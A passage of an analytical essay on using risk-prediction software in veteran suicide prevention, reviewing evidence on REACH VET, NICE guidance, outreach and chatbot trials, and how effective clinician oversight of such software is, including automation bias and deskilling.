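The studies that Spittal and colleagues pooled had a typical suicide risk of 0.7% a year, much higher than in the example because many of them covered psychiatric patients. Putting that risk into the formula gives a positive predictive value of 6%, the figure they report, which is lower than people might expect from a tool with a specificity of 95%. The same arithmetic applies to newer methods. One of the pooled studies was a 2025 test of a neural network on veterans who had been psychiatric inpatients, a group at unusually high risk. Of the patients the network flagged, 1.6% died by suicide within 180 days.

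### What a 1.2% risk can justify

In the example, the score flags about 82 patients who would survive for each one who would die. Acting on the flag alone makes sense only if the expected benefit to that one patient is more than about 82 times the harm to each of the others.

An offer of help can pass this test. A phone call costs some staff time and may upset a person who was not suicidal, but he can decline whatever the clinician offers. If calls prevented even one in ten of the deaths on the list, the service would save six lives with 5,000 calls. (That success rate is invented too. The evidence on what outreach achieves is a separate matter.)

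Detention fails the test because a hospital that held everyone on the list would detain 82 people for each one who was going to die, and that one might still die after leaving. Some of the 82 would probably avoid doctors afterwards. The score cannot justify detaining a particular patient, though a clinician may still have good grounds to do so, such as a plan the patient described that morning.

Refusing care is the least defensible use of the risk score. An unflagged patient's risk of dying is 0.0388%, compared with an average of 0.04%, so knowing that a patient was not flagged barely changes the estimate of their risk. A clinic that turned away unflagged patients would turn away 97% of the people who were going to die.

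The score estimates who is likely to die, but a clinician with one free appointment wants to know who would benefit most from it. A clinician who followed even a perfect risk ranking could give the appointment to the wrong person. For this reason, VHA officials proposed directing some outreach to veterans who were disengaging from treatment.

### The case against predicting at all

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England. Its guideline on people who have harmed themselves, *Self-harm* (2022), includes the instruction "Do not use risk assessment tools and scales to predict future suicide". NICE also tells staff not to use these tools to decide whom to treat or discharge.

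NICE applies the same two prohibitions to sorting patients into low, medium and high risk, which clinicians often do without software. The guideline therefore doesn't favour clinicians over risk scores in the comparison of AUCs. NICE recommends that a mental health professional instead assess the patient's needs and write a risk formulation, which explains how that patient's risks relate to each other and informs the care plan.

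These rules rested on little evidence. NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) covered the benefits and harms of risk assessment, including by machine learning. It found two studies good enough to use, but both compared ratings by different kinds of staff, and neither tested what happens to patients when a service adopts a tool. The committee relied mainly on its members' experience, which included services that offered some treatments only to patients whom staff had rated as high risk. It decided against calling for research on machine learning because it thought new evidence was unlikely to change practice.

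NICE states that its recommendations are not mandatory and don't override a professional's judgement about an individual patient. A patient who was refused therapy because of a low score could cite the guideline in a complaint, but departing from it is not in itself unlawful.

NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025) extends the approach to mental health care generally and calls static risk categories "unacceptable", partly because suicidal impulses can change within minutes. That is a fair objection to any score that a hospital computes once a month. It also points out that 80% of mental health patients who die by suicide were rated as low or no risk at their last contact. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if staff rate most patients as low risk, most deaths will occur in that group even when the ratings are informative. In the worked example, 97% of the deaths were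 among unflagged patients, although flagged patients had 30 times the average risk.

In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, the Oxford psychiatrists Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) object that the NICE committee reached firm conclusions from almost no evidence and left out a large body of research on how accurately models predict. They accept that denial of care is a serious worry, but argue that staff without tools also deny care and that nobody has measured whether tools make this more common. They contrast NICE's position with a 2024 guideline from the VA and the Department of Defense, which supports screening and treats the effects of prediction models as an open question. They also oppose using models in practice before researchers have tested their effect on patients. The article includes a declaration that Fazel helped develop some of the models it cites.

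Supporters of prediction can also argue that a low predictive value is good enough if the response is cheap and safe. Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation that estimated how accurate a test must be to justify its cost. At a specificity of 95%, the test needed a sensitivity of only 17% when paired with a programme of contact and follow-up, and 36% when paired with a course of cognitive behavioural therapy. The pooled models, with a sensitivity of 45%, would exceed both thresholds if they performed as well in the simulated population.

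Spittal and colleagues are not persuaded, because more than half of the people who go on to die would fall below the threshold and might miss an intervention that could have helped them. They would rather give every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm a proper assessment and effective aftercare.

That answer is strong for patients who are already in the hospital, because staff can assess them all. It works less well for REACH VET. VA clinicians can't assess every patient each month, and most patients have no appointment at which anyone would ask about suicide. Without the list, a flagged veteran who hasn't mentioned suicidal thoughts may hear from nobody, and the veterans below the threshold would be no better off.

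The danger that NICE's committee described would still arise if clinics used the list to ration care that other patients also need. Although VA intends REACH VET to add to its usual care, the time a clinician spends on a flagged veteran is unavailable to other patients. If a short-staffed clinic reserved its therapy slots for flagged veterans, the score would determine who goes without treatment, even if a clinician made every decision.

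## Whether software can replace human contact after a patient is flagged

The case for phoning flagged veterans rested on an invented success rate, and a model's accuracy doesn't show whether real outreach comes close to that rate. However accurate the model is, flagging patients prevents nothing unless someone acts on it. A good conversation can also help a patient whom no model flagged. It helps to know what outreach achieves when people do it before asking whether software could do it instead.

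### What REACH VET's outreach achieved

Flagged veterans tend to improve whether or not anyone helps them. The model adds points for a recent suicide attempt, so many veterans join the list during an unusually bad period, and fewer of them will attempt suicide in the next six months than in the last six. In a simple before-and-after comparison, all of this improvement, known as regression to the mean, would look like an effect of the programme.

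McCarthy and colleagues dealt with this by running the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, to find the veterans it would have flagged. In both periods they also followed veterans just below the threshold, who ranked between the top 0.3% and the top 0.1% and got no outreach from the programme. The study covered 173,313 people. The table shows how the share of veterans with a documented suicide attempt changed from the six months before the model picked them out to the six months after.

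| Period | Top 0.1% | Tier just below | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018, with the programme | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |
| 2014–2015, before the programme | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |

Attempts in the top tier fell by 7 points even without the programme, so only the further 2-point drop can be credited to it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, their estimate rose to 5 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 6). The paper calls this a 5% reduction in the probability of a documented attempt, but the figure comes from subtracting proportions, so it seems to mean five percentage points. The adjustment more than doubled the estimate, which is odd because the groups differed only modestly in age and sex, so I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

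The other gains were modest. Among flagged veterans with no safety plan in the previous two years, 16.8% had a new one within six months, compared with 12.8% of their counterparts before the programme. Flagged veterans completed slightly more outpatient appointments and had slightly fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits, but their outpatient mental health visits did not clearly change in number.

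The study found no reduction in deaths. Within six months, 84 of 30,288 flagged veterans died by suicide (0.28%), compared with 92 of 36,602 in the earlier period (0.25%). But the researchers calculated that they would have needed about 430,000 observations to detect a 10% reduction, roughly three times what they had.

Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, studied the question again, using 266,246 observations and up to two years of follow-up. They reported hazard ratios, where a figure below 1 means a lower death rate than expected without the programme.

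| Follow-up | Hazard ratio for suicide | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.18 | 0.83 to 1.69 |
| 12 months | 1.25 | 0.94 to 1.67 |
| 24 months | 0.92 | 0.68 to 1.24 |

All three intervals include 1, so the researchers could not tell whether the programme prevented deaths. At two years, the data are consistent with anything from about a third fewer suicides to about a quarter more. If the comparison is fair, a very large benefit, such as a halving of deaths, is unlikely. Detecting a 10% difference over a year would take about 1.4 million patients. Dent and colleagues suggest the programme may do less for men and for people who use more lethal methods, since people who die by suicide are more often male, older and physically ill than those who survive an attempt. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

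VA has described this record selectively. In February 2024, Worthington told a House subcommittee that REACH VET had identified over 117,000 veterans, and he listed the improvements, including fewer attempts (*Artificial Intelligence at VA*, 2024). His statement did not mention the result for deaths, which VA's researchers had published in the same 2021 paper as the improvements.

### What a comparison without randomisation can show

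VA also runs Solid Start, which contacts people who have recently left the military. Military Times' *Veteran suicides declined in 2024 for second straight year* (2026) reports a suicide rate of 30.5 per 100,000 among veterans the programme reached and 42.7 among those it tried but failed to reach. VA officials cited the difference as a sign that the programme works. It may well work, but the veterans it reached were probably also more likely to have a working number and a settled address, and less likely to be avoiding contact with people.

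The same article reports that veterans in VA care have a higher suicide rate than veterans outside it. VA attributes this to its patients' complex needs, and hardly anyone concludes that VA care causes suicide. That reasoning is sound, and it should also apply when the raw comparison makes VA look better.

The REACH VET evaluation is much better than this because McCarthy and colleagues counted every flagged veteran, including those whom nobody reached. Their method assumes that, without the programme, the gap between the two tiers would have changed by the same amount in both periods. They found small differences in trends before the flag for most outcomes, including attempts, which could explain some of the apparent benefit. The programme could also look less effective than it was, because clinicians who watch a patient closely may record attempts that would otherwise go unnoticed.

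The evaluation compared the whole programme with no programme, and the researchers could not separate the effects of its components. The benefit, if real, might come from the chart review, the call, the safety plan or the extra appointments. No flagged veterans were assigned an automated message instead of a call, so the results can't show whether the caller had to be human.

The result may not transfer to other settings either. In Psychiatric Times' *Should Accrediting Bodies Require AI for Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings?*, opponents of a mandate point out that REACH VET works through outpatient care with structured follow-up. An emergency department has to decide within hours whether to admit someone or send them home.

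### Trials of alerts and outreach

Randomised trials remove most of these doubts, because chance decides who gets the intervention. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports one in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt, which had no universal screening for suicide risk. A model scored each patient at check-in. If it estimated the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days at 2% or more, the record system randomly showed the clinician either a pop-up that interrupted their work or a notice in the side panel of the patient's record, which they could open or ignore.

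| | Pop-up alert | Side-panel notice |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

In the same clinics a year earlier, clinicians documented an assessment in 8% of comparable encounters. The pop-up therefore changed what clinicians did, while the side-panel notice apparently did not. A hospital using the side-panel notice could truthfully say that a clinician decides in every case, even though no documented assessment would follow in 96% of cases.

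The trial can't show that either alert prevented harm. Staff recorded no suicidal thoughts, attempts or psychiatric admissions in either group over the next 30 days. That is strange, because the model's predictions averaged a little over 3%, or about 19 attempts among 561 patients. Clinicians assessed hardly anyone in the side-panel group, so their assessments can't explain why no attempts were recorded there. Perhaps the model overstated risk in neurology patients, or some patients went to other hospitals for visits that don't appear in Vanderbilt's records.

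The closest randomised test of the outreach itself had discouraging results. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* describes how health systems searched their records for outpatients at raised risk and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group continued with usual care and was not contacted. Staff offered the second group a care management programme, in which they assessed risk and helped patients get the follow-up they needed. They offered the third group an online course, with reminders from a coach, in skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment that teaches people to tolerate distress. Both programmes ran mainly through secure messages in the patient portal.

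In the results, published in *JAMA* in 2022, care management did not reduce self-harm, and the skills course may have increased it. The results included everyone offered a programme, even people who never replied. That dilutes any benefit to those who took part, but it matches what a health service would get from sending the same messages.

People worked in both programmes, so this was not a trial of software alone. But the contact was remote, written and cheap to repeat, and a health service that automated outreach would probably buy something similar. The possible harm from the skills course suggests that an offer of help may hurt some recipients even if they can decline it. This weakens the common assumption, also used in the worked example, that an unnecessary offer wastes little more than staff time.

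Studies of more personal contact have found better results, but their designs were weaker. Stanley and colleagues (2018) compared VA emergency departments and found that patients who made a safety plan with staff and then received follow-up phone calls had less suicidal behaviour over six months than patients who had usual care. They did not randomise, and the two groups attended different hospitals, which may have differed in other ways. They also did not test the safety plan without the calls.

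*Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* (2020) described the efficacy of the interventions that follow an alert as uncertain, and it mostly still is. Some better evidence is coming from a trial in three health systems, described in *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (2025), in which sites move from usual care to a risk model in a random order. The model would help identify patients who skip or deny the question about suicidal thoughts on a depression questionnaire, after which the usual process can stop. Clinicians would still assess patients, so this trial also will not show what happens without them.

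### The case for automation

Comparing software with an attentive clinician who calls on time understates the software's value if many patients never get such a call. GAO's *Helping Veterans in Crisis is More than Just Taking the Initial Call* (December 2026) reports that many veterans may face long waits at VA medical centers after contacting the crisis line, particularly for treatment of post-traumatic stress disorder. VA can refer them to private providers, but some are unwilling to take veterans with complex needs.

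Patients also struggle to get through by phone. Todd (2026), in *VA watchdog finds nearly a million calls from vets seeking care*, reports on an inspector general's review of 15 VA facilities. Together, 13 of them had no record of what happened to nearly a million of 2.1 million attempted calls to specialty clinics over a year. Many of the calls were to mental health and radiology clinics. Some of the callers may have reached someone quickly, but VA has no way of knowing. An automated system would at least answer and log every call.

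Another argument for software is that patients may tell it about suicidal thoughts they would hide from a clinician, because a clinician could send them to hospital and the software seems to have no such power. This is plausible, but a service that acts on these disclosures has to pass them to someone, and the software may lose some of its advantage once patients know this.

Advocates of new approaches most often cite a figure about access to care. About 62% of the veterans who died by suicide in 2024 had received no VA health care that year or the year before, according to The Clermont Sun's *Report documents 6,488 veteran suicides in 2024* (2026). The share was 61% in 2023, according to the Louisiana Department of Veterans Affairs' *LDVA Shares VA National Veteran Suicide Prevention Annual Report Findings*, though that figure counts only care in the year before death. REACH VET scores only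 recent VA patients, so it cannot flag most of these veterans, however many clinicians VA hires to make calls. Veterans can use a chatbot on a phone without enrolling or making an appointment.

This is a good reason to offer a chatbot to veterans whom nobody is going to call, but a poor reason to stop calling the others. Replacing the clinicians who phone flagged veterans would take away contact those veterans now have and do nothing for the 62%. The two proposals are easy to confuse because both involve a chatbot and cite veteran suicide.

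There are also ways besides software to reach people outside VA. The Clermont Sun reports that VA used an information-sharing agreement with civilian health providers to identify and contact more than 140,000 at-risk veterans who had not come to it for care. Nearly 50,000 veterans have used a benefit, available since 2023, that pays for emergency suicide care at any hospital. People outside VA care may also still see other doctors. Walsh and colleagues cite research showing that 77% of people who die by suicide saw a primary care provider in the year before their death, so a prompt to a family doctor might reach many of the people VA cannot.

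### Chatbots and suicidal users

In 2025 Heinz and colleagues published a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot built for therapy. Symptoms of depression and anxiety improved more among people who used it for four weeks than among people on a waiting list. This is evidence that a chatbot can help with symptoms, but a waiting list is a weak comparison. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial tested a chatbot under human supervision.

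*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) shows in more detail what that supervision involves. The researchers, whose listed affiliation includes a digital therapeutics company, recruited users for a wellness chatbot called Sona through online research panels. Users answered a depression questionnaire in the app, and any sign of suicidal thoughts alerted a team of counsellors, who phoned the user. In the second phase, a separate language model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7) also read each conversation after it ended and raised an alert if it found signs of suicidal thoughts. The counsellors rather than the software judged how serious the risk was.

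| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users screened | 624 | 650 |
| Users who triggered an alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26.5%) |
| Average time until staff began outreach | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Alerted users whom staff reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |

Phase 2 recruited only people with at least mild symptoms, which probably accounts for some of the increase in alerts. Staff also began sending text messages to people who didn't answer the phone.

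The counsellors were fast, but most of the people they tried to help never spoke to them or replied. VA staff reached 71% of the flagged veterans they tried to contact in December 2018. The groups are too different for a strict comparison, but VA clinicians were mostly calling their own patients, while the chatbot's counsellors were strangers. In *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior*, a trial of a smartphone treatment for body dysmorphic disorder, clinicians reached participants within hours after 11 of 12 risk alerts. Those participants had enrolled for treatment and knew a study team was monitoring them.

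The alerts also create a large workload. The 650 users in phase 2 generated 284 alerts in 30 days. At that rate, 10,000 similar users would generate about 145 a day, each needing a response from a trained person within minutes. A service that adopted a chatbot because it was short of clinicians could find that it needed them to respond to alerts instead. Dropping the human follow-up would avoid this, but the study did not test a service without it.

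The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot or the calls prevented any harm. It does offer a little evidence that users were candid, since they disclosed suicidal thoughts even though the app had told them that staff would get in touch. It is unknown whether they would have told a person the same things.

Chatbots have done badly without staff to support them. Glasner and colleagues cite a test of 29 chatbots, some sold for mental health, in which none met the criteria for acceptable detection and management of suicidal thoughts. Newer models may pass such a test, but that would show only that a chatbot gives suitable replies to invented users, not that suicidal people are safer for having talked to it.

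### Failures on the human side

VA's own crisis line is a useful test of whether having a person at the other end is enough. GAO's health care director, Hundrup (2025), told the Senate in *Veterans Crisis Line* that the line answered 98% of about 3.1 million calls within 20 seconds from fiscal year 2021 to 2024, above its goal of 95%.

The line does less well at matching callers with the right person. It has a specially trained unit for callers who are abusive, threaten staff or ring very often. Since March 2024, if nobody in that unit is free, the system has sent the caller straight to an ordinary responder, 84% of whom had not had the unit's training. As a result, waits fell and fewer callers gave up. VA did not know whether call quality had fallen, because it had not compared the calls.

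Chat and text have a different problem, which is that responders may have to handle two conversations at once. Of the chat responders who answered GAO's survey, 47% said they often or always did. Task & Purpose reports that simultaneous conversations made up 12% of chats and 8% of texts, and that people in them were more likely to give up before getting help. A chatbot would not have this limit, so the argument for automation fits chat best, though hiring more responders would also fix the problem. Software also caused some of the trouble. Until VA had it corrected, the chat platform could pass a veteran back and forth between two responders who were both away from their desks.

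The steps after the first contact are weaker still. GAO found that the line keeps no prepared list of local emergency services, such as mobile mental health teams, so responders search for them while the person in danger waits. Some places won't send anyone when too few police are on duty, and a chatbot would run into the same shortage. VA records whether its suicide prevention coordinators follow up after a referral, but not whether they speak to the veteran. A separate report by VA's inspector general, *Review of Emergency Dispatch and Facility Transport Processes* (2026), led VA to agree to improve two-way communication and to study the workload of the assistants who arrange emergency help.

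Accountability has also been poor. In the U.S. Congress record of the June 2025 hearing, the committee's chairman said he understood that, 21 months on, the crisis line had still not completed an internal investigation into staff conduct before and after a veteran's suicide. In July 2024 the line withdrew its procedure for telling families when its mistakes contributed to a death. Its officials told GAO that the underlying VHA rule covers clinical services, and that crisis responders are not considered providers, clinicians or health care professionals. By that interpretation, Carey's assurance about "providers" did not cover the crisis staff Budzinski had asked about.

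These failures don't mean that human services are bound to get worse. Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026) reports GAO's finding that three federal hotlines, including VA's, largely maintained their performance through the 2025 job cuts. VA's clinics have improved their screening since an inspector general criticised it. Power 107's *VA suicide screening doubles after watchdog found mass failures* reports that 55% of patients had a completed annual screen in fiscal year 2023. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA boosts Veteran suicide risk screening, evaluations to record levels* (2026) puts the share at 88% by March 2026 and reports that 96% of those at risk had a full evaluation within a day. The increase is large, though less than the doubling in Power 107's headline, and VA achieved it without taking clinicians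 out of the process.

### Which decisions software could take over

Software already selects which patients to flag. The REACH VET evaluation gives moderate support for continuing this, provided that clinicians and screening still identify patients in other ways.

Software could also take over part of the decision to make contact. The rule on a first flag is to call everyone, so little judgement is lost if software books the call, reminds the clinician and keeps redialling when nobody answers. The Vanderbilt trial suggests that these reminders should interrupt clinicians. Letting software decide that a veteran does not need a call is different, because no trial has tested a filter that removes people from the list.

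Current evidence is against replacing human conversation with software after a patient is flagged. Low-intensity written outreach did not reduce self-harm, and the chatbot studies with encouraging results relied on staff. There is almost no evidence on whether software can decide what care to give, because none of these trials let software choose a suicidal patient's treatment and then measured the outcome.

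The missing experiment would directly compare a clinician's call with an automated message, using the same list of flagged patients. VA could run a cautious version without taking a call away from anyone, because veterans who are flagged again get no new call by default. It could randomly assign some of these veterans to receive an automated check-in, with a clinician ready to respond, and leave the rest under current practice. Given the *JAMA* result, VA would need to watch for harm from the first month.

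## What makes human review effective

Clinician review protects patients only if the clinician notices the software's errors and corrects them. Effective oversight therefore requires a reviewer with the information, time, skill and authority to do both. A service can keep a promise that "a clinician decides" without providing effective oversight. In the Vanderbilt trial, clinicians who got the side-panel notice had full authority over every case but documented a suicide risk assessment in 4% of them.

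Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The least demanding form is handover, in which a person takes over when the software fails. Error detection is harder, because the person has to notice a wrong output from software that seems to be working. The most demanding is synergy, in which people follow the software when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, so that the two together do better than either alone. VA's officials did not specify which of these they meant. A hospital has achieved handover if its staff phone patients from last month's list when the dashboard crashes, even if nobody there has ever questioned a flag.

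### Four conditions for the reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what has to be true of the person doing the reviewing. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and they propose four conditions:

- Causal power: the reviewer can change what happens. A stop button that doesn't work fails this condition, and so does an objection that nobody reads.
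- Epistemic access: the reviewer knows enough to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: the reviewer can choose an action and carry it out. Severe tiredness can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep paying attention.
- Fitting intentions: the reviewer wants to do the job properly.

For Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective reviewer is a responsible person who also meets the fourth condition, having the right intentions. They treat all four conditions as matters of degree and deliberately leave open how much of each is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of control. That is reasonable in a theory, but a hospital and a patient arguing over a broken promise of oversight would disagree about how much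 is enough.

A clinician who receives a first REACH VET flag can oversee the veteran's care but has very little power to check or change which veterans the model flags. She can read his chart, change his medication and decide what to say to him. But she can't see the veterans just below the threshold, so she can't check whether the model was right to rank him above them.

### A clinician who approves every flag unread

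Suppose VA required a clinician to click "approve" before anyone contacted a flagged veteran, and one clinician approved every flag without opening a chart.

A reviewer who can refuse a recommendation has causal power, but her review can still fail for reasons that depend on her working conditions. If she has an hour to clear 200 flags, she has 18 seconds for each, and her employer has made it impossible for her to get the information she needs (epistemic access). If she has the whole afternoon and the information is one click away, but she doesn't look because she would rather do something else, her intentions are at fault. More staff would fix the first problem but not the second, which calls for supervision.

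Her case also shows a problem with the theory, because if responsibility requires knowledge, a clinician could avoid responsibility by not reading. The natural solution is to hold her responsible for knowing whatever she could easily have found out, so that ignorance excuses her only when the job made it unavoidable.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish human reviewers by their causal role. They call a human in the loop "constitutive" because the process can't proceed without that person's action, and a human on the loop "corrective" because that person can stop or redirect a process already running. They argue that oversight in the sense of Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is a corrective role, which requires preparation and a real capacity to intervene. By that definition, a clinician who approves everything isn't an overseer, even though nothing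 can happen without her click. A trained person who watches an automatic process and can halt it may protect patients better than a compulsory signature does.

The same person can hold both roles, and in a short-staffed clinic often will. Baum and Laux warn that someone who helps run a process may lose the critical distance needed to judge it. They suggest having a second person, elsewhere in the organisation, look at patterns across many cases. With REACH VET, for example, a clinician reading one woman's chart could not have discovered that the first model left out military sexual trauma or gave extra points to divorced men. Journalists and veterans' groups found this by examining the model as a whole.

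Signing off without a real choice may also weaken the sense of responsibility a signature is supposed to create. In a drone-crash experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash than participants who had one. Because these are self-reported feelings about a drone crash, they are only suggestive evidence about hospitals.

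### What happens when the software is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The clearest clinical demonstrations come from radiology, where researchers know the right answer from biopsies or later scans.

In Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed that an AI system was suggesting a rating for each one. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

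| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half the images right, although they could see every image and had the authority to disagree.

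The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers did not compare these results with unaided reading, as Diagnostic Imaging's *New study AI bias and mammography assessment* reports. Part of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped the radiologists or because the 12 images were harder. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the system was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists respond to what they believe is an AI product.

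A newer experiment deals with both problems. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study published in July 2026. Ten readers examined mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool missed. Readers' median sensitivity on those cancers fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often with the tool, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47 unaided.

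False alarms did less harm. On healthy images that the tool had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, perhaps because some marks carried low suspicion scores that reassured them. False alarms may mislead inexperienced readers more easily. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while very experienced readers did not change their ratings.

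The missed cancers are the closer parallel to suicide prevention. A reader who sees no mark looks a little less carefully, even without consciously trusting the software, and a clinician who sees no flag may do the same.

AI support can still improve radiologists' average performance. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, which used 150 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer, readers had a higher average AUC with AI support than without it. But software that is usually right can raise average accuracy while making reviewers worse at their job of catching its errors.

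#### Explanations and language models

Regulators often propose that software explain its outputs so clinicians can spot mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea on hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

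A hospital can't assume that an explanation will make its reviewers sceptical of a model. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy 4.4 percentage points above their baseline, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations did not significantly reduce that harm. The clinicians worked from written cases, without a patient to examine or a colleague to ask, so they may do better on a ward.

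Language models explain their advice fluently, which could make wrong advice more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but identified no study that had tested it directly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, found a different problem. Wrong risk estimates from a language model significantly reduced the accuracy of the trainees' management decisions, but not of their BI-RADS ratings. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, the trainees still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate.

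Auditors who checked only the ratings would have concluded that the trainees were resisting the software. Auditors in suicide prevention would make the same mistake if they checked whether clinicians agree with a risk level but not whether the patient got a safety plan.

### When a reviewer adds errors

Reviewers make mistakes both by accepting wrong AI advice (automation bias) and by rejecting sound advice ("algorithmic aversion"). *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns about both. Whether review helps depends on how often reviewers make each mistake.

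Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. Two reviewers check its work, and each overrides 2% of the 950 correct decisions, but one catches more errors than the other.

| | Reviewer who catches 30% | Reviewer who catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Software errors | 50 | 50 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 15 | 40 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 19 | 19 |
| Errors at the end | 54 | 29 |

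The first reviewer leaves more errors than the software would have made alone. If e is the software's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer catches and w the share of correct decisions she wrongly overrides, review reduces the number of errors only when:

c × e > w × (1 − e)

With the figures above, she has to catch more than 38% of the errors to reduce the total number. That threshold rises as the software improves. If the software made only 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, a reviewer who caught all 10 but still overrode 2% of the correct decisions would leave about 20 errors, twice as many as she started with.

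Research on real tasks fits this pattern. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding people reduced performance where the AI was better than they were, but where it wasn't, the combination did better than either alone.

The example treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. Suppose each software error leaves a patient at risk without a call, and each error the reviewer adds means one unnecessary call. If a missed patient is ten times as bad as an unnecessary call, the software's 50 errors do 500 units of harm. The reviewer who catches only 30% of them reduces the total to 369, with 350 from the 35 patients still missed and 19 from the 19 unnecessary calls. Whether a reviewer helps therefore depends on how much harm her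 own mistakes do, as well as on how many of the software's errors she catches.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer's catch rate can also fall over time, because people who rely on software get less practice at the task. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. It compared only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI, before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

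The doctors were experienced, and the decline appeared within months. But the study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload after the AI arrived could explain part of the decline. The study also concerns a visual task, so the result may not carry over to reading charts or talking to patients.

If it does carry over, using the software erodes the skill that oversight depends on. Hospitals count on clinicians to catch the software's errors because those clinicians learned to do the work without it. In the example, a drop in the catch rate from 80% to 30% would let through 25 more errors per 1,000 decisions, while the software's accuracy statistics stayed the same. Trainees may never acquire the skill at all.

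REACH VET probably poses little danger of this kind, because it ranks six million patients, a task clinicians never did by hand. Software that summarises charts or conducts interviews would be different, because clinicians learn to judge risk by doing both.

### Green's case against oversight requirements

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, others require that a person be free to override it, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" review. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence suggests they mostly can't. Reviewers defer to wrong outputs, and when they override, they tend to override correct ones.

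He then argues that an oversight rule built on this assumption can leave the public worse off than no rule. Officials who would hesitate to adopt a flawed algorithm adopt it because a person will check it, which deflects criticism without fixing the flaws. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score predicting reoffending as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it needs a better safeguard than the judge's freedom to ignore it.

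Oversight rules also shift blame to front-line staff. After facial recognition software led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and the department disciplined the officers involved. The chief himself had said the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use the software were more responsible than the officers who followed it.

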